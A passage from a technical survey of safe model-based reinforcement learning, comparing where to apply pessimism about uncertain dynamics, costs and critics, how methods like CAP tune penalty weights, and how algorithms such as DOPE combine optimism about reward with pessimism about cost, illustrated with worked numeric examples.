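In practice, methods often mix the two kinds of uncertainty. An agent that pools simulated episodes from all ten models and averages the worst 10% also gets 60 for the corridor, but that number doesn't show whether more data would help. *MOPO* deliberately uses a penalty that captures both kinds. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates them by training several cost critics that each learn quantiles of the cost return. The quantiles describe chance, and the differences between critics reflect missing knowledge. During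 exploration, the method uses those differences to *lower* the cost estimate, so its agent is cautious about chance but optimistic where it lacks knowledge.

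## Where to apply the pessimism: dynamics, immediate cost or long-run cost

A cost estimate can contain up to three learned parts. The dynamics model predicts where the robot will go, the cost model predicts whether a step there is unsafe, and a cost critic, if the agent has one, predicts the total future cost. Any of them can be wrong, and researchers have added pessimism to all three:

| Where the pessimism enters | Pessimistic estimate |
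|---|---|
| Dynamics: worst whole model | max over models b of Σₜ c(sₜᵇ) |
| Dynamics: worst model at each step | Σₜ max over models b of c(sₜᵇ) |
| Dynamics: penalty per step | Σₜ γᵗ ( c(sₜ, aₜ) + λ_pessimism ‖σ(sₜ, aₜ)‖ ) |
| Cost model: upper bound | Σₜ γᵗ ( μ_cost(sₜ, aₜ) + β σ_cost(sₜ, aₜ) ) |
| Cost critics | max over critics i of Qᵢ(s, a), or the mean of the Qᵢ plus k times their standard deviation |

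Here sₜᵇ is the state that model b predicts for step t, μ_cost is the cost model's prediction, and σ_cost is its uncertainty. Qᵢ(s, a) is critic i's prediction of the total future cost after action a in state s. Ma and colleagues and Wendl and colleagues derive the penalty per step from the error of the dynamics model.

### Five models that each predict one collision

Suppose a robot must drive through five doorways, and each collision has a cost of 1. Five equally credible models each predict exactly one collision, each at a different doorway.

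- Every model predicts a total of 1, so the worst whole model gives a cost of 1.
- At every doorway, some model predicts a collision. Taking the worst model at each step and adding up gives 5.
- At every doorway, the mean prediction is 0.2 and the standard deviation is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. The mean plus one standard deviation is 0.6, and the sum over the doorways is 3.

With a budget of 2, the robot may take this route under the worst whole model but not under either of the other estimates.

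The answers differ because adding up the worst cost at each doorway can combine costs from different models, whereas finding the worst total requires using one model for all five doorways. Which answer is right depends on how the uncertainties about the doorways are related. If a single pallet stands in one of the doorways and nobody knows which, the robot will hit it once, so 1 is right. If each doorway independently has a 20% chance of being blocked, five collisions are possible, although the chance is only 0.03%. In that case, an agent that must allow for everything it cannot exclude should use 5.

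The answer of 3 is the mean plus one standard deviation of the *total* only if the outcomes at the five doorways are perfectly correlated, as when there is a 20% chance that the robot is too wide for all of them. The total is then 5 or 0, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If the outcomes are independent, the standard deviation is 0.89, and the mean plus one standard deviation is 1.89. With the single pallet, the mean plus one standard deviation is 1. Adding standard deviations step by step therefore tends to overstate the uncertainty of the total, especially on long routes. The sum can still work as a penalty if the designer tunes its weight.

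The stepwise worst case also combines states from different trajectories. In the model where the robot collides at the first doorway, it may reach the second at an angle, but the sum takes the cost of the second doorway from a model in which the robot arrived straight. An opponent who switched models would have to continue from the state that the last model produced. With five models and five steps, checking every sequence of switches would take 5⁵ = 3,125 simulations.

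Critics lose a different kind of information, namely where each model predicts the collision. Five critics, each trained on one of the five models, would all predict a total cost of 1 at the start. Their maximum would be 1 and their disagreement 0, even if every model predicted the collision in a different place.

### Robust cross-entropy planning

The planner of Liu and colleagues uses the stepwise worst case. Four or five networks each simulate their own trajectory for a candidate sequence of eight actions. The planner averages the predicted reward over the networks, but for the cost it takes the highest prediction at every step:

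cost of a plan = Σₜ βᵗ max over b of c(sₜᵇ)

In this formula β is a discount factor, which they set to 0.4.

The constraint allows no predicted cost, so the difference between 1 and 5 doesn't affect which plans pass. Both numbers are above zero whenever at least one network predicts a collision. The difference would matter with a positive budget, such as Safety Gym's usual 25.

The discount matters only when no plan passes and the planner must choose among the plans with the lowest cost. At 0.4 per step, an immediate collision outweighs collisions at all later steps combined, because 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … is less than 0.67. The planner therefore prefers plans whose first predicted collision comes as late as possible, which gives the robot time to replan.

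In the first 10,000 training steps, the robot had 16 unsafe steps on PointGoal1 and 231 on PointGoal2. A planner that instead subtracted a large penalty from the reward had 184 and 746. Both planners used the same models and simulated trajectories the same way, so the comparison shows the value of putting safety strictly before reward. It doesn't show how much using the worst-case cost across the networks contributed, because Liu and colleagues report no version that averages the cost instead.

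Pessimism about the dynamics protects against errors in predicting where the robot will end up, but not against a cost that the agent has not learned. All the networks share one cost classifier. If its training data contains no broken vases and it labels contact with vases as safe, every simulated trajectory through a vase has zero predicted cost, including the worst one. A dynamics penalty also misses this cost wherever the robot's motion is easy to predict.

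### Doubt about the immediate cost

Wendl and colleagues first develop their theory for an agent that knows the cost function. In an appendix they let the agent learn it, and replace the cost of each step with the upper end of the cost model's error range:

c̃(s, a) = μ_cost(s, a) + β σ_cost(s, a)

The dynamics penalty is added to c̃, so each step contributes c̃ + λ_pessimism ‖σ‖. In the proof, c̃ is at least as high as the true cost along a trajectory of the mean dynamics model if the cost model is calibrated, and the dynamics penalty covers the difference between the mean dynamics and the worst plausible dynamics. The guarantee therefore needs both the pessimism in c̃ and the dynamics penalty.

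They also have very different weights. In the earlier example with four state dimensions, β was 2 and λ_pessimism was 5,940. A wrong immediate cost changes the estimate for one step, while a wrong next state can change the cost of every later step.

Wendl and colleagues also give a more compact version, which treats the cost as one more output of the dynamics model and multiplies the combined uncertainty by λ_pessimism + β. This is still a valid upper bound but can be far looser. For a step with a cost uncertainty of 0.1 and no uncertainty about the dynamics, the separate terms add 0.2 to the cost, while the compact version adds 594.

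An upper bound on the immediate cost can't correct errors in the predicted trajectory. If the dynamics model wrongly predicts that the robot will stay on familiar floor, σ_cost is small there and the bound adds almost nothing to the predicted cost. The bound also depends on σ_cost being large where the cost model is wrong, which is hardest to achieve for kinds of harm missing from the data.

### Pessimistic cost critics

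A cost critic covers the risk beyond the planner's horizon, which Liu and colleagues leave to future work.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, make a single critic pessimistic, without an ensemble and without a dynamics model. In their tasks a failure, such as a toppled block, ends the episode, so the expected total cost equals the probability of failure. A critic normally learns by reducing the squared difference between Q(s, a) and a target, which is the observed cost plus the predicted future cost from the next state. They add a further term to this loss:

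α ( average Q over the actions in the data − average Q over the policy's actions )

Minimising this term raises the critic's estimate for actions that the current policy favours and lowers it for actions that are common in the data. If the critic can fit every state and action separately, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target + α ( π(a | s) / b(a | s) − 1 )

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a, and b(a | s) is the share of that action in the data for state s.

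Suppose the policy swerves 80% of the time and brakes 20% of the time, while the data contain 20% swerving and 80% braking. With α = 0.1, one update raises the cost estimate for swerving by 0.3 and lowers the estimate for braking by 0.075. The average over the policy's actions rises by 0.225. This average can never fall below the target, although the estimate for a single action can.

The added cost disappears only when the mix of actions in the data matches the policy, which tends to happen as the policy settles and collects its own data. A hundred times more data in the same proportions would leave the added cost unchanged, so it is not quite a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

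Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the critic both to train the policy and to screen its actions. At each step, the agent samples up to 100 actions from the policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated probability of failure. This agent and one that used an ensemble of safety critics both eventually had almost no failures, but the agent with the conservative critic got there much earlier in training. It still failed quite often at the start, even with a permitted failure probability of zero, because the critic was inaccurate until it had learned from some failures.

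More recent work takes the maximum over an ensemble. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) study agents that adapt to a new task from their interaction history, with all network weights frozen. Before each action, a shield compares the highest critic's prediction with the part of the budget that the agent has not yet spent:

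margin = remaining budget − max over i of Qᵢ(s, a)

If the margin is negative, the shield divides the action's weight by e for each unit of predicted cost over the remaining budget. Suppose the remaining budget is 5 and the policy takes a shortcut with a probability of 70% and a detour with 30%. Three critics predict costs of 3, 4 and 7 for the shortcut, and 2, 3 and 4 for the detour. The highest prediction for the shortcut is 2 over budget, so its weight falls to 13.5% of the original and its probability to 24%. Using the shortcut's average prediction of 4.67 instead would have left the policy unchanged.

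Taking the maximum makes an underestimate less likely but doesn't rule it out. In Kwon and colleagues' theorem, the margin can shrink at the next step by the amount the critics underestimated, plus an allowance for error in the predicted next state. After a short period of adaptation, the shielded agent had a higher return than a strong baseline on four of five benchmarks and an equal or lower cost on all five. These results are for the whole shield, so they don't separate the effect of taking the maximum from the effect of checking the budget.

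*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) penalises only the disagreement between critics. The method builds on PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, where the policy update already includes the predicted mean cost. Suppose, to simplify, that an action has a predicted cost of 4 and the critics disagree by 1. Adding the upper estimate of 5 to the existing 4 would give 9, which counts the mean cost twice. Adding only the disagreement gives 5. The shield of Kwon and colleagues avoids this double counting because it compares a single estimate, which has to include the mean, with the budget.

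*BCPPO* sets the size of its penalty using Bachelier's 1900 option-pricing formula. Hou and colleagues treat the critics' predictions as a Gaussian and calculate the expected excess over a threshold about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. Since the threshold moves with the mean, the mean cancels, leaving a constant times the disagreement. With the default settings, the policy update adds 0.0022 to the cost for each unit of disagreement.

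The Lagrange multiplier scales this penalty together with the ordinary cost, so the penalty has no effect once the agent has stayed within budget long enough for the multiplier to reach zero. In the main experiments, the multiplier was positive in only 14% of the logged policy updates, and in 0.1% of those on the four-legged Ant. An agent that has been safe so far may therefore receive no penalty for entering unfamiliar states, where the penalty is needed.

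Hou and colleagues measured the cost rate in the worst of 20 evaluation episodes, with and without the penalty. Without it, the rate rose from 0.515 to 0.550 on a pushing task and fell from 0.414 to 0.356 on a button task. Both changes are small compared with the variation between training runs.

### What disagreement between critics measures

Critics can disagree because data are missing, or because they start from different random weights and learn from noisy targets. Hou and colleagues tried to tell these causes apart. For 15 trained policies, they removed one region from the data, trained five new critics on the rest, and scored how well the critics' disagreement identified the missing region in separate episodes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. As a control, they trained critics on the same amount of data drawn at random from all regions.

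| How they chose the missing region | Score with the region removed | Score of the control | Gain over the control | Gain over a control with noisy targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large observation values | 0.753 | 0.585 | 0.168 | 0.126 |
| A random direction in the state and action data | 0.670 | 0.571 | 0.099 | 0.110 |

Missing data therefore raised the disagreement by more than this amount of noise could explain, but the disagreement did not show where the critics were wrong. On the policies' own trajectories, its rank correlation with the prediction error was −0.03, and it identified the largest 10% of errors with a score of 0.52, hardly better than guessing.

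One likely reason is that all five critics learn from the same targets. Each target is the observed cost plus one network's estimate of the later cost. If that estimate is too low, all five critics learn the same low value, so their estimates match despite the error. When Hou and colleagues trained the critics on the actual cost totals of finished episodes, removing the region with large observation values improved the correlation between disagreement and error by 0.128, compared with 0.003 with the shared targets. Using the actual totals gave no clear improvement for the other region.

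The same weakness affects critics that train inside a single learned dynamics model. If the model leaves out a hazard, none of the critics encounters it in training, however many there are. An agent trained this way also needs some pessimism about the dynamics.

### Counting the same doubt more than once

Each placement misses something, so it is natural to combine them. Wendl and colleagues' sum is sound because its two terms cover different errors. Combining placements causes problems when several additions respond to the same missing data.

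Suppose a route passes through an unvisited corner and has a predicted cost of 4, and that adding 3 would fairly account for the missing data. A dynamics penalty of 3 raises the estimate to 7. Five critics then learn from the penalised costs. Their average prediction is 7, but they disagree, with a standard deviation of 1.5, because they have no real data from the corner either. Using the mean plus two standard deviations raises the estimate to 10. With a budget of 8, the agent could take the route under the dynamics penalty alone but not under both penalties, although it knows equally little about the corner in either case. Using only the critics' mean would remove the second penalty, but also the protection against errors in the critics' own training.

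None of the experiments above shows which placement is best, because none keeps the agent, the data and the budget fixed while changing only where the pessimism is applied. Bharadhwaj and colleagues compare two kinds of pessimistic critic, and Wendl and colleagues vary the weight of their dynamics penalty. Hou and colleagues move the disagreement term from the cost to the reward, but there it becomes a bonus for uncertainty. With that change, the cost rate in the worst evaluation episode of the pushing task rose from 0.515 to 0.843. This is weak evidence against rewarding uncertainty and little help in deciding where to penalise it.

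A fair comparison would also have to match the size of the penalties, since one placement can look safer than another only because it adds more to the cost. The same problem can arise within a single placement. Hou and colleagues replaced their formula with a direct penalty on disagreement, keeping the same nominal weight. Costs on the navigation tasks fell, but the direct penalty was 69 times as strong. The two penalties are mathematically identical when their weights are matched.

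## How large the uncertainty penalty should be: fixed and adaptive weights

An uncertainty penalty is a measured uncertainty multiplied by a weight. The weight given by the proofs is too large to use in practice. For 64 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.1, the tabular theorem gives u = 8.6/√n, where n is the number of visits. Ma and colleagues instead use κ/√n, and the largest fixed κ they tried on grids of this size was 0.1, which is 86 times smaller.

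Outside small grids, the theoretical weight may be impossible to compute. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains robots in simulators with randomised physical parameters and derives a penalty from the distance between the simulated and real dynamics. Estimating that distance, or the smoothness constant that multiplies it, requires data from the real robot, which the method does not use. It instead uses the variance of the simulators' next-state predictions, multiplied by a constant chosen by experiment.

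### Why one weight does not fit every task

The weight κ is measured in cost per unit of uncertainty. Measuring positions in centimetres instead of metres multiplies a standard deviation by 100 and a variance by 10,000, so κ has to shrink by the same factor to keep the penalty unchanged. Ma and colleagues use a standard deviation in one task and a variance multiplied by a constant in another, so a κ of 1 in the first task can't be used to choose κ for the second. Their appendix gives the constant as 10,000 in its text and 100,000 in its list of settings.

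The right value also depends on how wrong the model is where it is uncertain, and this changes as the model learns. Ma and colleagues warn that a low κ leaves the agent unsafe, while a high κ discourages exploration and can destabilise training.

A designer can try several fixed weights and keep the best. As and colleagues tested nine weights from 0 to 0.95 on a cart-pole balancing task, under several ranges of motor strength. A weight of 0.6 met the budget in every setting but reduced the reward. Wendl and colleagues varied the weight on a related task and found that larger values met the constraint consistently, while smaller ones earned more reward. Pessimistic critics have the same free parameter. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) adds k standard deviations to the mean of its cost critics and leaves k to the designer. Such searches include weights that are too small, so some runs are unsafe,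 which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a robot.

### Conservative and Adaptive Penalty

Ma and colleagues let the agent adjust κ during training. Their method, Conservative and Adaptive Penalty (CAP), runs as follows:

1. Collect some data with a random policy and choose a starting κ. On small grids, the algorithm starts at 10 and halves κ until the planning problem has a solution. In larger tasks a person sets the starting value.
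2. Fit the model to all the data so far.
3. Find the policy or plan with the highest predicted reward whose inflated cost, the sum of c + κu over the steps, is within budget. A linear program does this on grids, and the cross-entropy method does it elsewhere.
4. Run one episode in the real environment, store the data and add up the real cost J_c, without any penalty.
5. Set κ to max(0, κ + α(J_c − d)), where α is a learning rate, and return to step 2.

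Where the cost of a step is either 0 or 1, the penalty works differently. The cost network outputs a score that is positive when an unsafe step is more likely than not, and the agent counts the step as unsafe if the score plus the penalty is above zero. A score of −3 means a 5% chance of harm, but with a penalty of 4 the step costs 1. The penalty can never push the cost of a step above 1. (The formula in the appendix omits κ here, presumably by mistake, since changing κ does change the results.)

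Here are three updates with invented costs, a budget of 25, α = 0.01 and a starting κ of 1. The last column shows a rule with an extra term, 0.02 times the latest gap:

| Episode | Real cost | Gap to budget | New κ, CAP's rule | New κ with the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | +20 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 30 | +5 | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 15 | −10 | 1.15 | 0.95 |

For a plan with a predicted cost of 19 and a total uncertainty of 5, CAP's rule gives an inflated cost of 24 before the first episode, 25 after the first, 25.25 after the second and 24.75 after the third. The agent may use the plan at every point except after the second episode.

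Ma and colleagues call their rule a proportional-integral controller, which is one that adds up all past gaps (the integral part) and also responds directly to the latest gap (the proportional part). Their printed formula contains only the integral part. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, classify the ordinary Lagrange multiplier update, which has the same form, as integral control.

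The missing proportional part matters because a sum of gaps keeps growing as long as the cost is over budget, even if the cost is already falling. In the table, CAP's κ peaks after the second episode, when the other rule has already begun to lower it. Stooke and colleagues saw the cost oscillate or overshoot in most Safety Gym environments when they adjusted the multiplier with integral control alone. Adding a proportional part damped the oscillations and kept the reward high over a wide range of learning rates. Ma and colleagues did not test a version of CAP with a proportional part.

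The experiments probably didn't use exactly the printed rule, either. On HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, the limit is 152 and the learning rate for κ is 0.1. A random policy has a cost of 53, so one episode at that cost would lower κ by 9.9, enough to take it from its starting value of 1 straight to zero. However, the list of settings gives Adam as the optimiser for κ. This standard algorithm divides each step by the typical size of recent gaps, which limits the change to roughly 0.1 per episode. It also averages over recent gaps, which smooths out noise but delays the response further.

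### Results on grids, a running robot and a racing car

Ma and colleagues first tested CAP on 100 gridworlds of size 8 × 8, each with its own random pattern of rewards and costs. Moves went in a random direction 20% of the time. Training lasted 30 rounds of 500 samples.

| κ | Final return | Final cost (limit 0.1) | Policies over the limit, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.494 | 0.098 | 0 |
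| 0.1 | 0.454 | 0.089 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.468 | 0.091 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.468 | 0.094 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.097 | 10.2 |

With adaptive κ, no policy exceeded the limit in any of the 100 grids, and the final return was close to the best possible. Each fixed weight was too small for some grids and too large for others. The κ sequences that CAP produced also varied widely between grids.

The grids are an easy test of the controller, because the experimenters know the environment and can calculate a policy's expected cost exactly. Ma and colleagues mention estimating it from a single episode only for the larger tasks. In the first round, CAP's average return was above that of the best feasible policy, which they explain by saying that the first policy may break the limit. This seems inconsistent with the count of zero, unless the count leaves out that round.

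On HalfCheetah, speed earns reward and also counts as cost. After 100,000 steps, or about 100 episodes, CAP had a return of 1,456 and a cost of 144, and an average of 1.7 episodes had exceeded the cost limit. The model-free methods trained for a million steps. PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, reached a return of 1,437 and a cost of 151, with 108 episodes over the limit. FOCOPS, which corrects each policy update to respect the constraint, reached a return of 1,591, but its final cost of 160 exceeded the limit, as did 203 of its episodes. At 100,000 steps, neither model-free method had exceeded the limit, because neither had learned to run fast enough to do so.

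In Car-Racing, the agent sees a 64 × 64 pixel image from above and must drive a random track without skidding. The cost limit is zero, so a single skid makes an episode a violation. After 200,000 steps, CAP had a return of 21.7 and an average cost of 0.4, with 93 violating episodes out of about 200. At the same point, FOCOPS had a return of 16.2 and 172 violations, and it needed a million steps and 581 violations to reach 23.4. PPO-Lagrangian had 101 violations and then learned to stand still, for a return of −3.2.

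Ma and colleagues repeated both tasks with fixed weights:

| κ | HalfCheetah: return | Cost (limit 152) | Violating episodes | Car-Racing: return | Cost (limit 0) | Violating episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149 |
| 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 |

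With a weight of 0 or 0.1, the agent often broke the limits, and with a weight of 10 it could not learn either task. But on HalfCheetah, a fixed κ of 1 was safer than CAP. The agent never broke the limit, though it used only 73% of the budget and earned 25% less reward than with CAP. CAP also starts at κ = 1 there, so its gain probably came from lowering κ until the robot ran close to the limit, which led to occasional violations. Ma and colleagues still had to choose the starting value for each task, and they used 0.1 for Car-Racing.

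### Where feedback from real cost falls short

CAP raises κ only after the robot has exceeded its budget, which is too late if the harm is serious. Safe episodes also lower κ. With a budget of 25 and α = 0.01, ten episodes at a cost of 15 reduce it from 1 to 0. The robot can then drive into an unvisited corner without any penalty, although it has learned nothing about that corner. Hou and colleagues' method has the same weakness, because its multiplier switches off the penalty after a safe period.

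A single episode also gives only a noisy measurement of a policy's expected cost. For example, a policy that incurs a cost of 200 in one episode out of ten and zero in the others has an expected cost of 20, which is within a budget of 25. Each zero-cost episode lowers κ by 0.25, and each high-cost episode raises it by 1.75. If κ starts at 1, four zero-cost episodes in a row bring it to zero, and the chance that the first four are all zero-cost is 66%. A smaller α would reduce these swings, but the controller would respond more slowly to a real problem. Averaging several episodes per update would also help, but it would require more real experience with each policy.

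With a budget of zero, the rule can never lower κ, because the real cost is never below the budget. In Car-Racing, every skid therefore raises κ permanently. The adaptive weight rises gradually from 0.1, and its success depends on how fast it rises and when training stops. A long enough run with occasional skids would raise κ to the levels at which the fixed-weight agents hardly learned to drive.

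Feedback also corrects only the overall size of the penalty, not how it varies across states. For HalfCheetah, u comes from the noise the networks predict, not from their disagreement. In the earlier example, that noise was the same on the familiar floor and in the unvisited corner, so no value of κ could make the penalty larger in the corner than on the floor. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* notes that researchers have interpreted such penalties as aleatoric, epistemic or both.

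CAP's result on HalfCheetah may therefore come more from a well-tuned safety margin than from caution in unfamiliar states. The return is close to ten times the cost for the adaptive weight and for fixed weights of 0.1 and 1, so the weight κ seems mainly to set how fast the robot runs. A useful control would replace the uncertainty penalty with a plain margin below the budget, adjusted by the same feedback rule, but Ma and colleagues did not run one. For Car-Racing, they do measure disagreement, using the variance between the predictions of five networks.

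### The penalty weight and the Lagrange multiplier

CAP's κ and the Lagrange multiplier λ are both adjusted according to the gap between real cost and budget. However, λ weights all predicted cost, whatever its source, while κ weights only the model's uncertainty.

The difference shows when a robot has to choose between three routes with a budget of 25:

| Route | Reward | Predicted cost | Uncertainty |
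|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplored lane | 12 | 15 | 10 |
| Familiar road | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Long detour | 6 | 5 | 0 |

The robot takes the lane and incurs a real cost of 40. We assume that one trip hardly changes the model. Once κ is above 1, the lane's inflated cost exceeds 25, and the robot switches to the familiar road, which is the best safe choice. Raising λ can never make the robot choose the road, because the lane has a higher reward and a lower predicted cost and so scores better at every λ. The robot stays in the lane until λ reaches 0.6 and then takes the detour.

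Raising κ does not help when the excess cost is unrelated to uncertainty. A planner with a short horizon may keep entering a familiar dead end even though it predicts each step correctly. The uncertainty there is close to zero, so κ keeps rising without making the planner avoid the dead end, while the higher penalty keeps it away from unfamiliar routes that may be safer.

λ and κ also depend on different scales. Stooke and colleagues point out that multiplying all rewards by ten makes the right λ ten times larger. The right κ depends on the units of uncertainty but not on the rewards, because κ appears only in the constraint.

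An agent that uses both a Lagrange multiplier λ and an adaptive uncertainty weight κ applies a penalty of λκ to each unit of uncertainty. If one bad episode raises λ from 0.5 to 0.6 and κ from 1 to 1.2, the penalty per unit of predicted cost rises by 20% and the penalty per unit of uncertainty by 44%. The two weights can overshoot together because both respond to the same gap between observed cost and the budget. CAP avoids this problem because its planners enforce the budget directly, without a multiplier.

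### Calibrating the penalty on held-out data

An agent can compare its estimated uncertainty with its prediction errors, which it can observe even in safe episodes, instead of waiting for real costs. Split conformal prediction is a simple way to do this. The designer sets aside n cases that the model has not trained on, gives each a score that is larger when the prediction is worse, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the score at position (1 − δ)(n + 1), rounded up. For any model, a new case from the same distribution then has a score of at most q with probability at least 1 − δ.

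For example, the score can be the error of the predicted next position divided by the ensemble's standard deviation. With 99 held-out steps and δ = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 3.2, an error bar of 3.2 standard deviations covers a new step with probability at least 90%. The designer can use this measured value in place of β, the width of the plausible set, but the guarantee is weaker because the proofs need the error bars to hold for every state and action. Nor does q give κ directly, since κ has to account for the later cost that one wrong prediction can cause.

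*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) uses conformal calibration for rewards in offline learning, where the agent has a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. The conformal score is the mismatch between the predicted value of a state and the observed reward plus the discounted value of the next state. UNIQ divides the disagreement between value networks by q to make it comparable across tasks, and the result determines how cautious the value estimate is in each state. In an ablation on four tasks, removing the calibration lowered the average score from 59.4 to 45.2. Most of the drop came from a task with a one-legged hopping robot, where the score fell from 59.3 to 16.1. These are single runs, and two that should both have had κ = 0 differ by 8 points on a walking task.

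UNIQ has a second penalty, κ times the uncalibrated disagreement. The calibration doesn't set κ, so Upadhyay still chooses it separately for each task. Using κ = 1 for every task lowered the score on the hopping task to 13.7, from 58.1 with κ = 0. Upadhyay names automatic selection of κ as the next step.

The same scheme would need a change before it could be used for costs. Early in training the value networks fit badly, so q is large, and dividing by it makes every state look well covered. In UNIQ this delays the benefit until q settles after about 300,000 training steps. A cost estimate built this way would be least cautious when the model was worst. Multiplying the uncertainty by an error ratio, as in the example with 3.2, would be safer, but the coverage guarantee would still weaken whenever a new policy reached states unlike those in the held-out data.

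Researchers have applied conformal methods to safety constraints, but apparently not to set the weight of an uncertainty penalty on expected total cost. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) bounds the gap between planned and true trajectories and keeps the plan that much further from danger. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) puts calibrated error regions around the predictions of a world model learned from images. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), calibration sets how high the predicted probability of a spill must be before a robot switches to a fallback controller. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) comes closest to the CMDP setting. It works offline and calibrates on labels that record whether a whole trajectory went over budget.

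Adaptive conformal prediction would suit an agent that keeps learning, because it updates the threshold q after every observation. In the version Upadhyay describes, an error above q raises q by η(1 − δ), and any other error lowers it by ηδ, where η is a step size. With δ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, these changes are 0.09 and 0.01, so q settles where one error in ten exceeds it. This is integral control again, but it responds to prediction errors instead of harm. *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Zhang and Luo, 2025) combines adaptive conformal prediction with control barrier functions, which restrict each action so that the state stays inside a safe region. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) uses the same combination to correct a fast approximate model whose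 uncertainty estimates are usually too low.

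## Optimism about reward combined with pessimism about cost

An uncertainty penalty discourages the agent from visiting places where its model is uncertain, but the penalty shrinks only when the agent collects data there. An agent that is only cautious can therefore remain uncertain about those places. A common remedy is to encourage the agent to explore where reward is uncertain and discourage it from going where cost is uncertain.

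The argument starts from the need to explore. An agent that repeats what it already knows never finds anything better, so it has to try actions whose results it can't predict well. If it overestimates the reward of such an action, it loses some reward, and the new data correct the estimate. If it underestimates the reward, it may never try the action, and the error stays. Overestimating reward is thus the cheaper mistake. Trying the action would also correct an underestimated cost, but the correction might take the form of a collision. The agent should therefore judge reward under the best plausible model and cost under the worst:

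maximise over π: max over f in F of J(π, f), subject to max over f′ in F of J_c(π, f′) ≤ d

Suppose a robot has a budget of 25 and three routes, with these invented ranges over the plausible models:

| Route | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar road | 10 | 20 |
| Side street | 5 to 14 | 10 to 22 |
| Unlit yard | 8 to 30 | 5 to 40 |

An agent that uses the middle of each range takes the yard, where it estimates a reward of 19 and a cost of 22.5. An agent that assumes the worst about both reward and cost stays on the familiar road and learns nothing. An agent that follows the combined rule excludes the yard, because its cost could be 40, and tries the side street, because its reward could be 14.

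### Optimism before safety

Optimism in the face of uncertainty predates its use in safe learning. R-Max (2003) applied it to rewards in problems with finitely many states, and UCRL (2010) applied it to transitions. The resulting policy performs as well as predicted if the optimistic model is right. Otherwise it performs worse, and the new data help rule that model out. Theorists measure performance by regret, the total reward lost over K episodes compared with always using the best policy. For UCRL, regret grows roughly as √K, so with four times as many episodes, the total loss doubles and the average loss per episode halves.

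In *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020) made the idea practical for neural network models. They used the same construction as the adversary described earlier, except that the extra controls work in the agent's favour. They tested it on a pendulum that the agent had to swing upright, with reward only near the top. When actions carried no penalty, both the optimistic agents and agents that averaged over the plausible models succeeded. When actions were penalised, the averaging agents left the pendulum hanging because the expected reward of a swing was smaller than the penalty, while the optimistic agents still solved the task. A safety cost can discourage movement in the same way.

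### Optimism about cost as well

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, extended the theory to CMDPs with finitely many states, but they were optimistic about cost too. Their algorithm lowers the cost estimate where data are scarce, so that the best policy always counts as feasible. The usual proof of low regret needs this, because it compares the agent's choice with the best policy. However, the agent breaks its budget while learning, and the sum of the amounts by which episodes exceed the budget can grow as √K over K episodes. If that sum were 1,000 after 10,000 episodes, it could be 2,000 after 40,000, even though the average excess per episode would have halved.

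Some later work, including *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same choice. An agent trained this way quickly learns which suspected dangers are harmless, but it does so by testing them.

Tao Liu, Ruida Zhou and colleagues introduced pessimism about cost in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021). They took the idea from constrained bandits, which are one-step decision problems, and called it "optimistic pessimism in the face of uncertainty". With high probability, their algorithm OptPess-LP never exceeds the budget, but it needs a safe seed whose cost is strictly below the budget. Their second algorithm works without a safe seed. It estimates cost optimistically but aims for a budget below the real one, and raises that target as data arrive. The total amount by which it exceeds the real budget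 stays below a constant, however long training lasts.

### DOPE

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, found that OptPess-LP was so cautious in practice that it kept using the safe seed for very long periods. Their own algorithm, Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration, assumes finitely many states and actions, episodes of H steps, rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step, and a safe seed with a known expected cost d_b below the budget d. It runs as follows:

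1. Use the safe seed for a fixed number of episodes.
2. Before each later episode, estimate rewards, costs and transition probabilities from all the data. Let β(s, a) be the error bound for a reward or cost, and β_p(s, a) the error bound for the transition probabilities, summed over next states.
3. Set the pessimistic cost to the estimated cost plus β + Hβ_p. The factor H covers the later steps that a wrong transition can affect.
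4. Set the optimistic reward to the estimated reward plus H/(d − d_b) · (3β + Hβ_p).
5. Choose a policy *and* a plausible transition model together, so that the optimistic reward is as high as possible and the pessimistic cost in that same model is within budget. A linear program does this.

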